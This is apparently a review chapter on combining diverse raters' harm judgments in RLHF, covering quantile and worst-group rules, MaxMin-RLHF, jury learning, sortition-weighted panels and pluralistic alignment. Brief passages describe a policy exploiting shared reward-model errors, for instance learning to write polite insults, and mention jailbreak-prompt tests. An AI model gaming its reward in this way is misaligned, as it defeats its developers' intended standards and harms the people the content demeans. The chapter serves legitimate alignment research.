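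*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that training can magnify even a narrow lead. With the KL penalty of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a lead of 0.01 points would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 22,000 if training reached its theoretical optimum.

The 5% quantile disregards the 2% of raters who object to the clean joke. The 1% quantile and the worst-off group rule give these most easily offended raters a veto, so both pick the refusal, although the other 98% prefer the joke. With 100 raters, the 1% quantile is the lowest score anyone gave, so a single careless rater can veto a response.

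The worst-off group rule also depends on how the developer divides the raters. If the 2% were counted as part of the 40%, the combined group's average for the clean joke would be (40 × 1 + 2 × (−10)) / 42, or about 0.48, and the clean joke would win. Each additional group the developer records is another group that can veto a response. A quantile avoids this problem because it needs no group labels.

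The classic argument for the mean is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates for reward models. The theorem assumes that individuals and society all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. The argument for the worst-off group rule comes from egalitarian ethics, which holds that a large benefit to many people need not justify leaving a few badly off. Both arguments assume that a given score means the same thing for different people.

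### A test of the lower quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the 1% quantile on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance form of DPL gave the article a higher average score than a refusal, but also a much wider spread, so the refusal ranked higher by the 1% quantile.

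In the earlier comparison with POPL, categorical DPL preferred the harmful response 13.4% of the time when it ranked responses by the low quantile of their scores, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its helpfulness accuracy was only slightly lower, at 66.2% against 68.2%. The improvement came from using the quantile, because the same DPL model did worse than the ordinary one when it ranked responses by average score. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, no better than guessing.

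This test has two limits as evidence about disagreement between people. First, the hidden context was whether raters had judged helpfulness or harm, not who the raters were. Each kind of judgment made up a large part of the data, so a much less extreme quantile might have worked too, and the result doesn't show how the 1% quantile would treat an objection from 2% of raters. Second, the researchers scored existing pairs of responses and didn't train a policy. A policy trained on the quantile could learn to write responses for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow spread.

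### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained policies using the worst-off group rule. They first proved a lower bound on how far a policy trained on a single reward falls short of what a group would want. The bound increases as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

Their method doesn't require demographic labels, only a record of which comparisons came from the same rater:

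1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of that rater's choices together. If one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, their product is 0.34. If another gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.18, so the rater joins the first group.
3. Refit each reward model to its own raters' comparisons. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
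4. Score the policy's responses with every reward model, find the group with the lowest average, and use PPO to raise that group's reward. Repeat this step, because a different group may now be worst off.

The policy therefore maximizes

(lowest group average of r(x, y, g)) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The rule averages each group's scores over all prompts, which weakens the veto in the joke example. Suppose the joke is one of 100 prompts, and on the other 99 the 40% average a score of 0.5 and the 2% average 0.9. The 40% are then worst off overall, and they prefer the clean joke to a refusal, so the rule picks the clean joke even though the 2% object. A group can veto a response only if it has the lowest average score across all prompts, so a few responses can seriously insult a group without making it worst off, as long as it likes the others.

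Chakraborty and colleagues began with film reviews written by GPT-2. Most of the simulated raters (80%) preferred positive reviews, and the rest preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This disagreement is easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups, but no single joke can satisfy both raters who want it to include a slur and raters who want the slur left out.

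They then used a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and had GPT-4 play raters from three pairs of groups with different preferences. When ten times as many raters came from one group in the first pair as from the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained policy's response over the original model's:

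| Training | Pair 1, group A | Pair 1, group B | Pair 2, group A | Pair 2, group B | Pair 3, group A | Pair 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten A raters per B rater | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The large gains for group B are relative to training on lopsided data. MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the second row, where its advantage is 1 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 prompts per test, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the results are promising but don't establish that the rule itself caused the gains.

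### When the worst-off group is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with fewer minority raters. MaxMin-RLHF trains each reward model only on its own group's data, so the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

Their alternative gives the reward models a shared layer, which learns from everyone which traits of a response matter, and a small separate part that learns how much each trait matters to each group. They tested it on film reviews and on grade-school math problems. In both tests, the simulated minority shared one preference with the majority, for brevity in the reviews and for correct answers in math. The table shows how well each policy satisfied the minority, on a scale from 0 to 1:

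| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small, but on math it did worse than separate models when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. Both methods fell well short of a policy trained on the minority's and majority's true scores, which reached 0.808 on reviews and about 0.415 on math. Sharing may also help less with harm. If the targets of a slur agree with other raters about everything except the slur, a reward model that learns partly from the other raters could learn their view of the slur too.

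Collecting more judgments from the small group addresses the lack of data directly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies an aggregation rule to data collection, choosing whom to ask next by weighing how much a new label would help, how well the data already serve that person, and any priority the developer has set. With human labels for 20% of comparisons and AI labels for the rest, its algorithm closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between policies trained only on AI labels and those trained only on true labels.

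Other work changes each group's influence during training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* compares a rule that adapts as PPO proceeds with standard ways of combining group rewards. *APPA* (2026) also uses an adaptive rule and reports both the average alignment across groups and the alignment of the lowest group. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it averages over questions before finding the lowest group, so a good result can hide a few questions on which a group fares badly.

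### Group robust preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores a developer could combine. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, therefore apply a worst-group rule to the training loss. They put the group's name in the prompt and choose the policy that minimizes

(highest group average of −log P(the rater's choice))

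The worst group here is the one whose choices the policy predicts worst, which need not be the one that likes its responses least.

The algorithm gives each group a weight. At every training step, it draws a comparison and raises the weight of the group it came from, with a larger increase when the loss is higher. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the policy in proportion to that group's weight. If two groups of equal size start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.3 and 0.9, multiplying each weight by e^loss and rescaling gives weights of about 0.35 and 0.65. Comparisons from small groups are drawn less often, so the algorithm makes each one count for more.

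Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the language model Gemma 2B and a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the highest loss and raised the lowest accuracy among the countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that had the lowest accuracy before this training began. The researchers say the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. They also warn that concentrating on the worst group can reduce average performance, and offer a setting that balances worst-group and average performance.

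A group can have a high loss because its members disagree. If a group splits 50–50 on every pair, its logarithmic loss can't fall below 0.69, even when the policy predicts the split perfectly. For a group that always splits 90–10, the minimum is 0.33. The algorithm could therefore keep adding weight to the divided group after the policy has learned everything it can from that group's judgments, and careless raters would have the same effect. The survey test couldn't show this problem because the researchers always treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one.

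Naming the group in the prompt also lets the policy answer each country differently. The policy then learns every group's preferences more evenly, but this doesn't settle what to say when groups disagree about a response that all of them might see.

### A guarantee for every group

Concentrating on the worst-off group can waste effort. Suppose one group has an average utility of 0.29 and could reach at most 0.30, while another has 0.50 and could reach 0.90. The worst-off group rule works on the first group, although there is almost nothing left to gain. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead compare each group's result with the best that group could have had:

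distortion = (group's average utility under its best fixed mix of responses) / (group's average utility under the policy)

In this example, the distortion is 1.03 for the first group and 1.8 for the second. Their algorithm learns one policy that can give different responses to users in different groups, even when the groups overlap. With enough comparisons, no group would much prefer any fixed mix of responses to what it gets, and every group's distortion is at most

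(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

Here β measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer. The limit is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. The limit gets worse as choices become more reliable because a person who always picks the response they prefer, however slight the preference, reveals nothing about how strongly they feel. The limit is much closer to 1 for a group whose members mostly share a favorite response.

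In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the approach's highest distortion for any group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no alternative beats in a vote of the whole population. Coffee suits this approach because only the drinker has to like it. But a user who asks for a joke with a slur may belong to a group that enjoys such jokes, and a policy that tells the joke would have low distortion for that group. The people the slur demeans don't receive the response, so their objection isn't counted.

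### Can scores from different groups be compared?

Brodkey and colleagues assume that everyone's utility lies on the same scale from 0 to 1, and that everyone's choices are equally reliable. Reward models trained separately for each group have no common scale, because only differences between scores affect their predictions. Suppose the reward model for the 2% in the joke example scores the responses 10, 10 and 20 instead of −10, −10 and 0. It predicts the same choices, because only the arbitrary zero point has moved. But the lowest group score for the clean joke is now 1, so the worst-off group rule picks the clean joke and the 2% lose their veto.

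The published MaxMin-RLHF algorithm compares groups' average rewards directly, so its choice of worst-off group may depend on where each reward model's zero point happens to fall. This also casts doubt on a theoretical result from Mukherjee and colleagues, that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy would give the most varied responses. Adding a constant to a group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing that group's ideal policy, so the result can hold only if something else fixes the zero points.

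Adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change which response has the highest mean, since every response's mean shifts by the same amount, but changing the scale can. If the 2% scored both jokes −50 instead of −10, the clean joke's mean would fall to −0.02 and the refusal would win. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes a scale, but one that reflects how consistently a group chooses. The gap in scores is 4.6 if 99% of one group slightly prefer a response, but only 1.4 if 80% of another group strongly prefer it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that choice frequencies can therefore badly misstate how much an improvement matters, and in its experiments, Bradley-Terry scores poorly predicted the ratings people gave directly.

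Developers could set the zero point by subtracting each group's score for a shared reference response, such as a refusal. This assumes that a refusal harms everyone equally. It probably harms someone asking how to leave a violent partner more than someone who wanted a joke.

Another option is a rule that doesn't require a common scale. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* lists the Nash bargaining solution as one, unlike the sum of utilities and the worst-off rule. The Nash solution picks the outcome with the highest product of gains over a fallback. Doubling one group's scores doubles every product, so the order stays the same. Without a fallback, adding a constant to one group's scores can change the result, and *Policy Aggregation* (2024) criticizes Nash and worst-off rules for this kind of sensitivity. But if the fallback is a refusal, both jokes leave the 2% worse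 off, so only the refusal is acceptable to every group and the 2% again have a veto.

A developer can also rescale the scores within each group. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response's reward with the rewards typical of its preference group, so a group with large scores doesn't dominate. But a group that mildly dislikes long answers can then have as much influence as one that feels threatened by a slur.

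There may be no right scale for comparing different people's utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable if they have a common unit, meaning some change that always raises everyone's utility by the same amount. If people's preferences differ too much, no choice of scales provides such a unit.

### How groups use a severity scale

People who rate harm directly on the same scale may use its numbers differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a statistical model of hate speech ratings in which each rater has a severity term, so a strict rater's 3 and a lenient rater's 2 can represent the same level of hate. This correction works if a rater's strictness shifts all of their ratings alike. If a group gives higher ratings because the content does more harm to its members, the correction could remove a real difference.

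In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) studied how demographic groups use such scales, without assuming that every group uses them the same way. They used two measures of how well a group's scores track an outside judgment of what is unsafe. The first checks whether an "unsafe" judgment becomes more likely with each higher score. Suppose experts call 20% of the images that one group scores 1 unsafe, 45% of those it scores 2, and 70% of those it scores 3. For another group, the figures are 40%, 38% and 41%. Averaging the scores would treat the step from 1 to 3 as equally meaningful for both groups, although the second group's steps hardly relate to the experts' judgments. The second measure checks whether a group gives unsafe items higher scores than safe ones overall.

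Mishra and colleagues studied ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. They found that Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure when experts supplied the outside judgment, but about as well as other groups on the second. Broad distinctions between safe and unsafe therefore seem more comparable across these groups than the finer steps of the scale.

When the groups were compared with the other crowd raters, Black groups did worst on both measures, which they had not done when compared with the experts. The researchers suggest that the experts' guidelines may cover harms to marginalized groups that the crowd as a whole overlooks. In the toxicity data used in jury learning, LGBTQ+ people and people who considered religion important did worse on the first measure when they were also compared with the other raters. A low result can therefore mean that a group perceives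 harm differently from the people it is compared with, and the researchers warn against using it to exclude anyone. Their measures also can't show whether a rating of 3 from one group stands for as much harm as a 3 from another.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking raters only whether a response is acceptable. The developer could then choose the most popular response that no more than 5% of raters call unacceptable. In the joke example, if raters reject whatever they score below zero, 42% reject the slur and 2% reject the clean joke, so the rule selects the clean joke. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's scale, though strict and lenient raters may still have different standards for what is acceptable. It also ignores how badly the response affects the 2%, who might be the people the joke is about. Applying the 5% limit within each group would protect them if the developer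 had recorded them as a group, but it would also give the same veto to any other group that small.

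## Training a text-generating model on a chosen mix of raters

Jury weighting only partly carries over from classifiers to chatbots. The scoring transfers easily, since a model that predicts how each juror would rate a comment can also predict how each would rate a chatbot's response, and a developer can train the policy on the jury's combined score. But the developer loses much of the control that makes a jury attractive. A classifier applies the jury composition directly to every comment, while a trained policy is also influenced by prediction errors and the choice of training algorithm, either of which can have a larger effect than the composition. Experiments with real raters show that changing whose judgments count changes what a policy writes, but usually only slightly.

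### Jurors who judge unfamiliar text

A classifier and a reward model must both predict ratings for text that no rater has seen. Gordon and colleagues found that predicted average ratings were close to the real averages for 550 juries of ten people, but those juries had rated comments from the same websites as the training data. A policy's responses change as it trains, so they become less like the text the raters judged.

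In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of the same size on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, averaging 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models pretrained with different seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. In a similar test on summaries, training a policy with reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more. A jury's accuracy on held-out ratings is therefore weak evidence about which responses it will reward once a policy is trained against it.

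### An error that every juror shares

A policy learns to exploit prediction errors, and averaging over jurors helps only if their errors differ. Suppose each of J jurors' predicted ratings has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of two jurors have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the jury's average is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. Twelve jurors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. A hundred such juries, 1,200 jurors in all, are equivalent to 2.0. Jury learning's predictions probably share errors, because a single network makes them all from the same representation of the text.

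Taking the median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but not of an error that affects most of them. If the insults in the training data were mostly crude, the network might learn to associate polite wording with little harm. It would then underestimate how harmful every juror, including members of the insulted group, would find a polite insult, and the policy could learn to write polite insults.

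The jurors would also seem to agree, so the developer would get no warning. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every juror overrates a response by 1 point, the scores look exactly like those of accurate jurors rating a response that is 1 point better. The developer needs an outside check, such as new ratings from the groups on the jury.

The problem grows as more responses are sampled from the policy. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the score overstates that response's quality by at most s × √(2 log K) on average, where s is the standard deviation of the jury's error. This assumes that the errors average zero and that large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve. If s is 0.3 points, the limit is 0.50 points for 4 responses and 0.87 points for 64.

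Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models helps but doesn't remove biases the models share. In best-of-n selection of summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge, five reward models with different pretraining together beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The choice between a mean, a median and a more cautious rule for combining the scores made little difference. A shared bias appeared when the researchers trained a chatbot with PPO. About half its responses became lists, although only 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble with a shared bias brings the policy closer to what that bias favors.

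A median also requires scores with a common zero point. If one juror's scores are all near −10, another's near 0 and a third's near 10, the median is always the second juror's score, and the other two jurors have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero. Jury learning doesn't need this correction because its jurors give absolute ratings.

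### How far apart the scores are

A toxicity classifier needs to know only which side of the threshold an average falls on, so it flags a comment rated 1.1 and one rated 4 alike. For a policy, the gaps between scores also matter. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of reward variance, the variance of the scores among responses the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

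(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore still train a policy very slowly if its scores are close together.

When a jury is divided over two responses, averaging its members' scores brings the rewards for those responses closer together. In an earlier example, one group scored a joke with a slur 1.39 points above the clean version, and another scored it 2.20 points below. If each group has half the seats, the joke with the slur scores 0.41 points below the clean version. For a policy that writes both jokes equally often, the reward variance is about 29 times smaller than it would be with the second group alone. When both groups reject a response, their preferences don't offset each other. The policy will therefore tend to learn what everyone condemns faster than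 it learns what people disagree about.

Some training algorithms remove this difference. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt (this "group" is unrelated to groups of raters). It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. With two responses, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the jury's scores differ by 0.41 points or 4, so a narrow verdict counts as much as a unanimous one.

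The combined result of these effects is hard to predict without training a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. With a judge model trained for the task, one policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained for as long with an off-the-shelf judge reached 542. In a separate test, the judge that was most accurate on fixed data did not produce the best policy.

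### Changing the jury after training

A company that launches its product in another country may want a different jury. A classifier can use the new jury on the next comment, but a trained policy has the old jury's judgments built into its parameters.

Best-of-n selection is the exception. The jury picks each response just before the user sees it, so the developer can change the jury's composition at any time. This takes more computation for every reply, and the jury can choose only among responses that the policy writes. If 10% of the policy's jokes on a topic are clean, 16 attempts include a clean one 81% of the time. Best-of-n selection also keeps the KL divergence from the original policy below log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 responses, which limits how far selection can exploit the jury's errors.

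### Three places to apply weights

A developer who wants a group to have half the influence can apply that weight in three places:

- when recruiting raters
- when fitting a model to their comparisons, by making some comparisons count more
- when combining the groups' predicted scores

Recruiting and reweighting aim at the same average, but recruiting provides more information. Suppose 10 of 100 raters belong to a small group, and the developer gives those 10 half the total weight. The average of all 100 ratings is then only about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted raters, because each rating from the 10 counts nine times as much as each of the others. Recruiting 50 people from each group avoids this loss. It also changes the prompts in datasets such as HH-RLHF and PRISM, where raters write their own, while reweighting can only use the conversations already collected.

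Weighting comparisons before fitting can even give the opposite result from weighting scores afterward. In the joke example, the first group picks the joke with the slur 80% of the time and the second picks it 10% of the time. The table shows how far the joke with the slur scores above or below the clean one:

| First group's weight | Weight comparisons, then fit one model | Fit each group, then average the scores |
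|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| 60% | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.20 | −0.41 |

At 60%, the joke with the slur wins if the developer weights the comparisons but loses if they weight the scores. Averaging scores gives the second group extra influence because the Bradley-Terry formula produces larger score gaps for groups that are closer to unanimous.

Combining the groups' scores afterward is the closest equivalent of jury learning. It lets the developer try other aggregation rules without refitting the reward model, but it depends on accurate predictions for each group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise keeps groups' preferences separate during reward learning, but its raters are simulated and differ only in how long or technical they like answers to be.

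DPO has no separate scores to combine, so developers can control the mix of raters only by choosing whom to recruit and how to weight their comparisons. The two closest experiments with real raters both used DPO for their tests of rater groups, so they show that the choice of raters can affect a policy, but they don't test a jury that scores each new response.

### A representative panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained policies on a chosen mix of raters. They drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 PRISM raters by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. The panel had to match the US adult population on seven attributes, including ethnicity, religion, education and age, to within 10% of each target share. Among lotteries that met these quotas, they chose the one that maximized the smallest chance any rater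 had of being selected.

They compared training on this panel alone with training on everyone and weighting each rater by the chance of selection, π_i. If L_i is the average loss on rater i's comparisons, the weighted version minimizes

(sum over raters of π_i × L_i) / 145

A rater with a 30% chance of selection counts three times as much as one with a 10% chance. The weighted loss equals the expected loss on a randomly drawn panel, so the two methods have the same objective.

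The researchers tested the policies using 75 principles for chatbots that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the policies' answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the policy trained on weighted comparisons beat the one trained on everyone's unweighted comparisons 52.0% of the time, and the policy trained on the panel's comparisons alone beat the unweighted policy 61.8% of the time.

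The demographic mix can't explain why the panel did so much better than the weights, since both were meant to match the same mix. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have been unusually good by chance. They also trained every policy for the same number of steps, so each of the panel's 5,737 comparisons was used about 20 times, while each of the 57,750 in the full set was used twice. The ranking stayed the same when they shortened the panel's training so that the policy changed less, but repetition could have affected the results in other ways.

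The 52.0% figure is a better measure of the effect of weighting, but it also includes the effect of a second change. The weighted version gives each person's comparisons a fixed total influence, while the unweighted version gives more influence to people who supplied more comparisons. Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the US, so the panel was less American than its quotas suggest. GPT-5.2 judged how well answers fit the principles, many of which may not concern harm.

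### The US-German study

Ali and colleagues compared the effect of choosing raters with the effects of several technical choices. Their 1,095 participants each rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. A chatbot without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they gave different scores on the five-point scale in 85% of cases.

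The researchers estimated group differences with a regression that accounted for the response and for each rater's general strictness. The table lists the statistically significant ones:

| Groups compared | Rating | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
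| Black and White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black and White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's (odds ratio 0.82). Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings.

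### Training on one group's ratings

The researchers then trained seven language models that had 1 to 14 billion parameters and lacked the usual safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity and marked each as emotionally aware or not. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

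Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from two groups. Besides the 0.035 difference in toxicity between training on women's and men's ratings, the researchers found differences in emotional awareness. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. Each increase is about 5 more emotionally aware responses per 100.

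Rating every response one step more toxic doesn't change the pairs DPO learns from, so differences in average ratings alone can't explain these gaps. The groups must also have differed in which responses they preferred or in how consistently they rated. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, agreement was 0.44 among Black raters, 0.35 among White raters, and 0.38 among men and among women, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

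The scores for emotional awareness also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates it. If its ratings are closer to White liberals' views, models trained on White liberals' ratings will score higher even if Black or conservative users would prefer the other models. The study had no Black or conservative users judge the results. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains policies with a reward model that conditions on a user's past preferences, but it too relies on language models (three of them) rather than the user to judge how well the responses fit.

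### Did keeping disagreement help?

Ali and colleagues next used toxicity ratings from everyone and varied how they prepared them. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the same models before this training:

| Ratings used | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All, five-point scale | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| All, three-point scale | 5,475 | −0.225 |
| All except neutral, two-point scale | Fewer than 5,475 | −0.198 |
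| Average for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each response | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater for each response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, which the researchers take as evidence that disagreement among raters is useful information. But keeping every rating also provided three times as many labels. Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison, because it gives one label per response, as majority voting does. Averaging did 45% better than majority voting. With three raters and five options, all three raters often choose differently, and the majority rule then picked one of their ratings at random. That may be why majority voting did little better than using a single rater.

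Averaging the ratings also worked about as well as keeping every rating, although an average doesn't show whether raters disagreed. The study therefore supports counting every rater's judgment and its strength, but gives little support for training on a spread of judgments instead of a single score.

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on two-point ratings. Part of this advantage could come from having more training pairs, because "agree" and "strongly agree" make a usable pair on a five-point scale but tie on the coarser ones. The researchers also converted five-point ratings to the other scales instead of asking people to use them, so the result doesn't show how people would rate with only two options.

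### DPO against GRPO

The training algorithm also made a large difference. With toxicity and emotional awareness ratings combined, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084 compared with the untrained models. GRPO changed them by only 0.020 and 0.029. The 0.139 difference in toxicity is about four times the effect of switching between men's and women's ratings.

However, this comparison doesn't show that DPO is generally better. During GRPO training, the model writes new responses that nobody has rated. The researchers define the reward as a number based on a human rating, from 1.0 for "strongly disagree" that a response is toxic to 0 for "strongly agree", but they don't make clear how a new response gets a rating. In *BiasGRPO* (2026), which trains models to avoid social bias, GRPO did better than DPO and PPO on every benchmark.

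Training on emotional awareness alone also lowered toxicity, by about 0.146, so much of the improvement may reflect a general shift toward kinder text. The researchers tested the models' general knowledge but not whether they had become less helpful or refused more harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would score very well on toxicity.

Each model in the group comparisons was trained on ratings from only one group. The study didn't test what happens when women have 30%, 50% or 70% of the influence, and the effect may not be proportional to their influence. All the prompts concerned gender, so the results provide little evidence about judgments of other content, such as religious insults or dangerous instructions.

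### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can't easily judge how much chatbots' harmlessness training still depends on human raters. In its 2022 work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic replaced human harmlessness ratings with AI feedback based on written principles, but that experiment doesn't show how the company trains its current models. Lambert describes industrial RLHF as closed, and says the field's open questions include who the raters are and whether to treat their disagreement as noise or signal.

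Companies' 2026 descriptions of their training data are too broad to show how many judgments of harm came from people, how many came from model judges, or whether any group got extra weight. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI lists synthetic data and human-generated text among the sources for GPT-6 Astra.

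In its published safety results, OpenAI reports how GPT-6 Astra handles particular kinds of requests, such as those for help with fraud or violent attacks. Anthropic's published results cite an automated assessment of behavior such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Neither company's results show whether the people a joke is about would find it more harmful than other people do.

A "jury" in a description of training does not necessarily represent people. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) trains advertising agents with a "jury reward" that comes from two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. It uses two to reduce the bias of models toward their own writing.

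Gordon and colleagues propose publishing the jury composition of classifiers. To do the same for a chatbot, a company would have to disclose whom it recruited as raters, how it weighted their comparisons and how it combined any group scores. A balanced pool of raters wouldn't ensure a balanced jury, because a few of them may have supplied most of the comparisons.

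## Models that can be steered to a group's standard of harm

A policy trained on a jury's combined score applies one standard of harm to everybody. A developer with a group-conditioned reward model could instead let the chatbot apply each group's own standard, so that a story about a bar has beer in it for users in one country and coffee for users in another. This avoids deciding which group's judgment to use, but only if a response affects nobody outside the group.

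### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can reflect people's differing views:

- Overton pluralism: the response covers every reasonable answer, meaning every answer that has some inconclusive evidence behind it or that a significant share of people would accept.
- Steerable pluralism: when someone specifies a perspective, such as a culture, a group or a value, the response faithfully reflects it.
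- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between Overton-pluralistic, steerable and distributional models with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model lays out the main positions. If a steerable model is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it bases its answer on that priority. If 50% of residents want more such streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change, a distributional model gives those answers in the same proportions.

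The three aims don't suit judgments of harm equally well. If a user asks whether a joke is offensive, a model can describe the range of opinion. But if the user asks for a joke, covering the range means printing a version with a slur next to a clean one. A distributional model would give the version with the slur to a fixed share of users at random, including people it demeans. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model will give common answers often, even if they are harmful. Steerable pluralism is the closest fit for a group-conditioned reward model, which already predicts what each group would accept.

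Matching a whole population doesn't show that a model represents the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model reverses them, choosing A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Overall, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the match looks perfect. Within each group, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) is

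(|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) / 2 = 0.6

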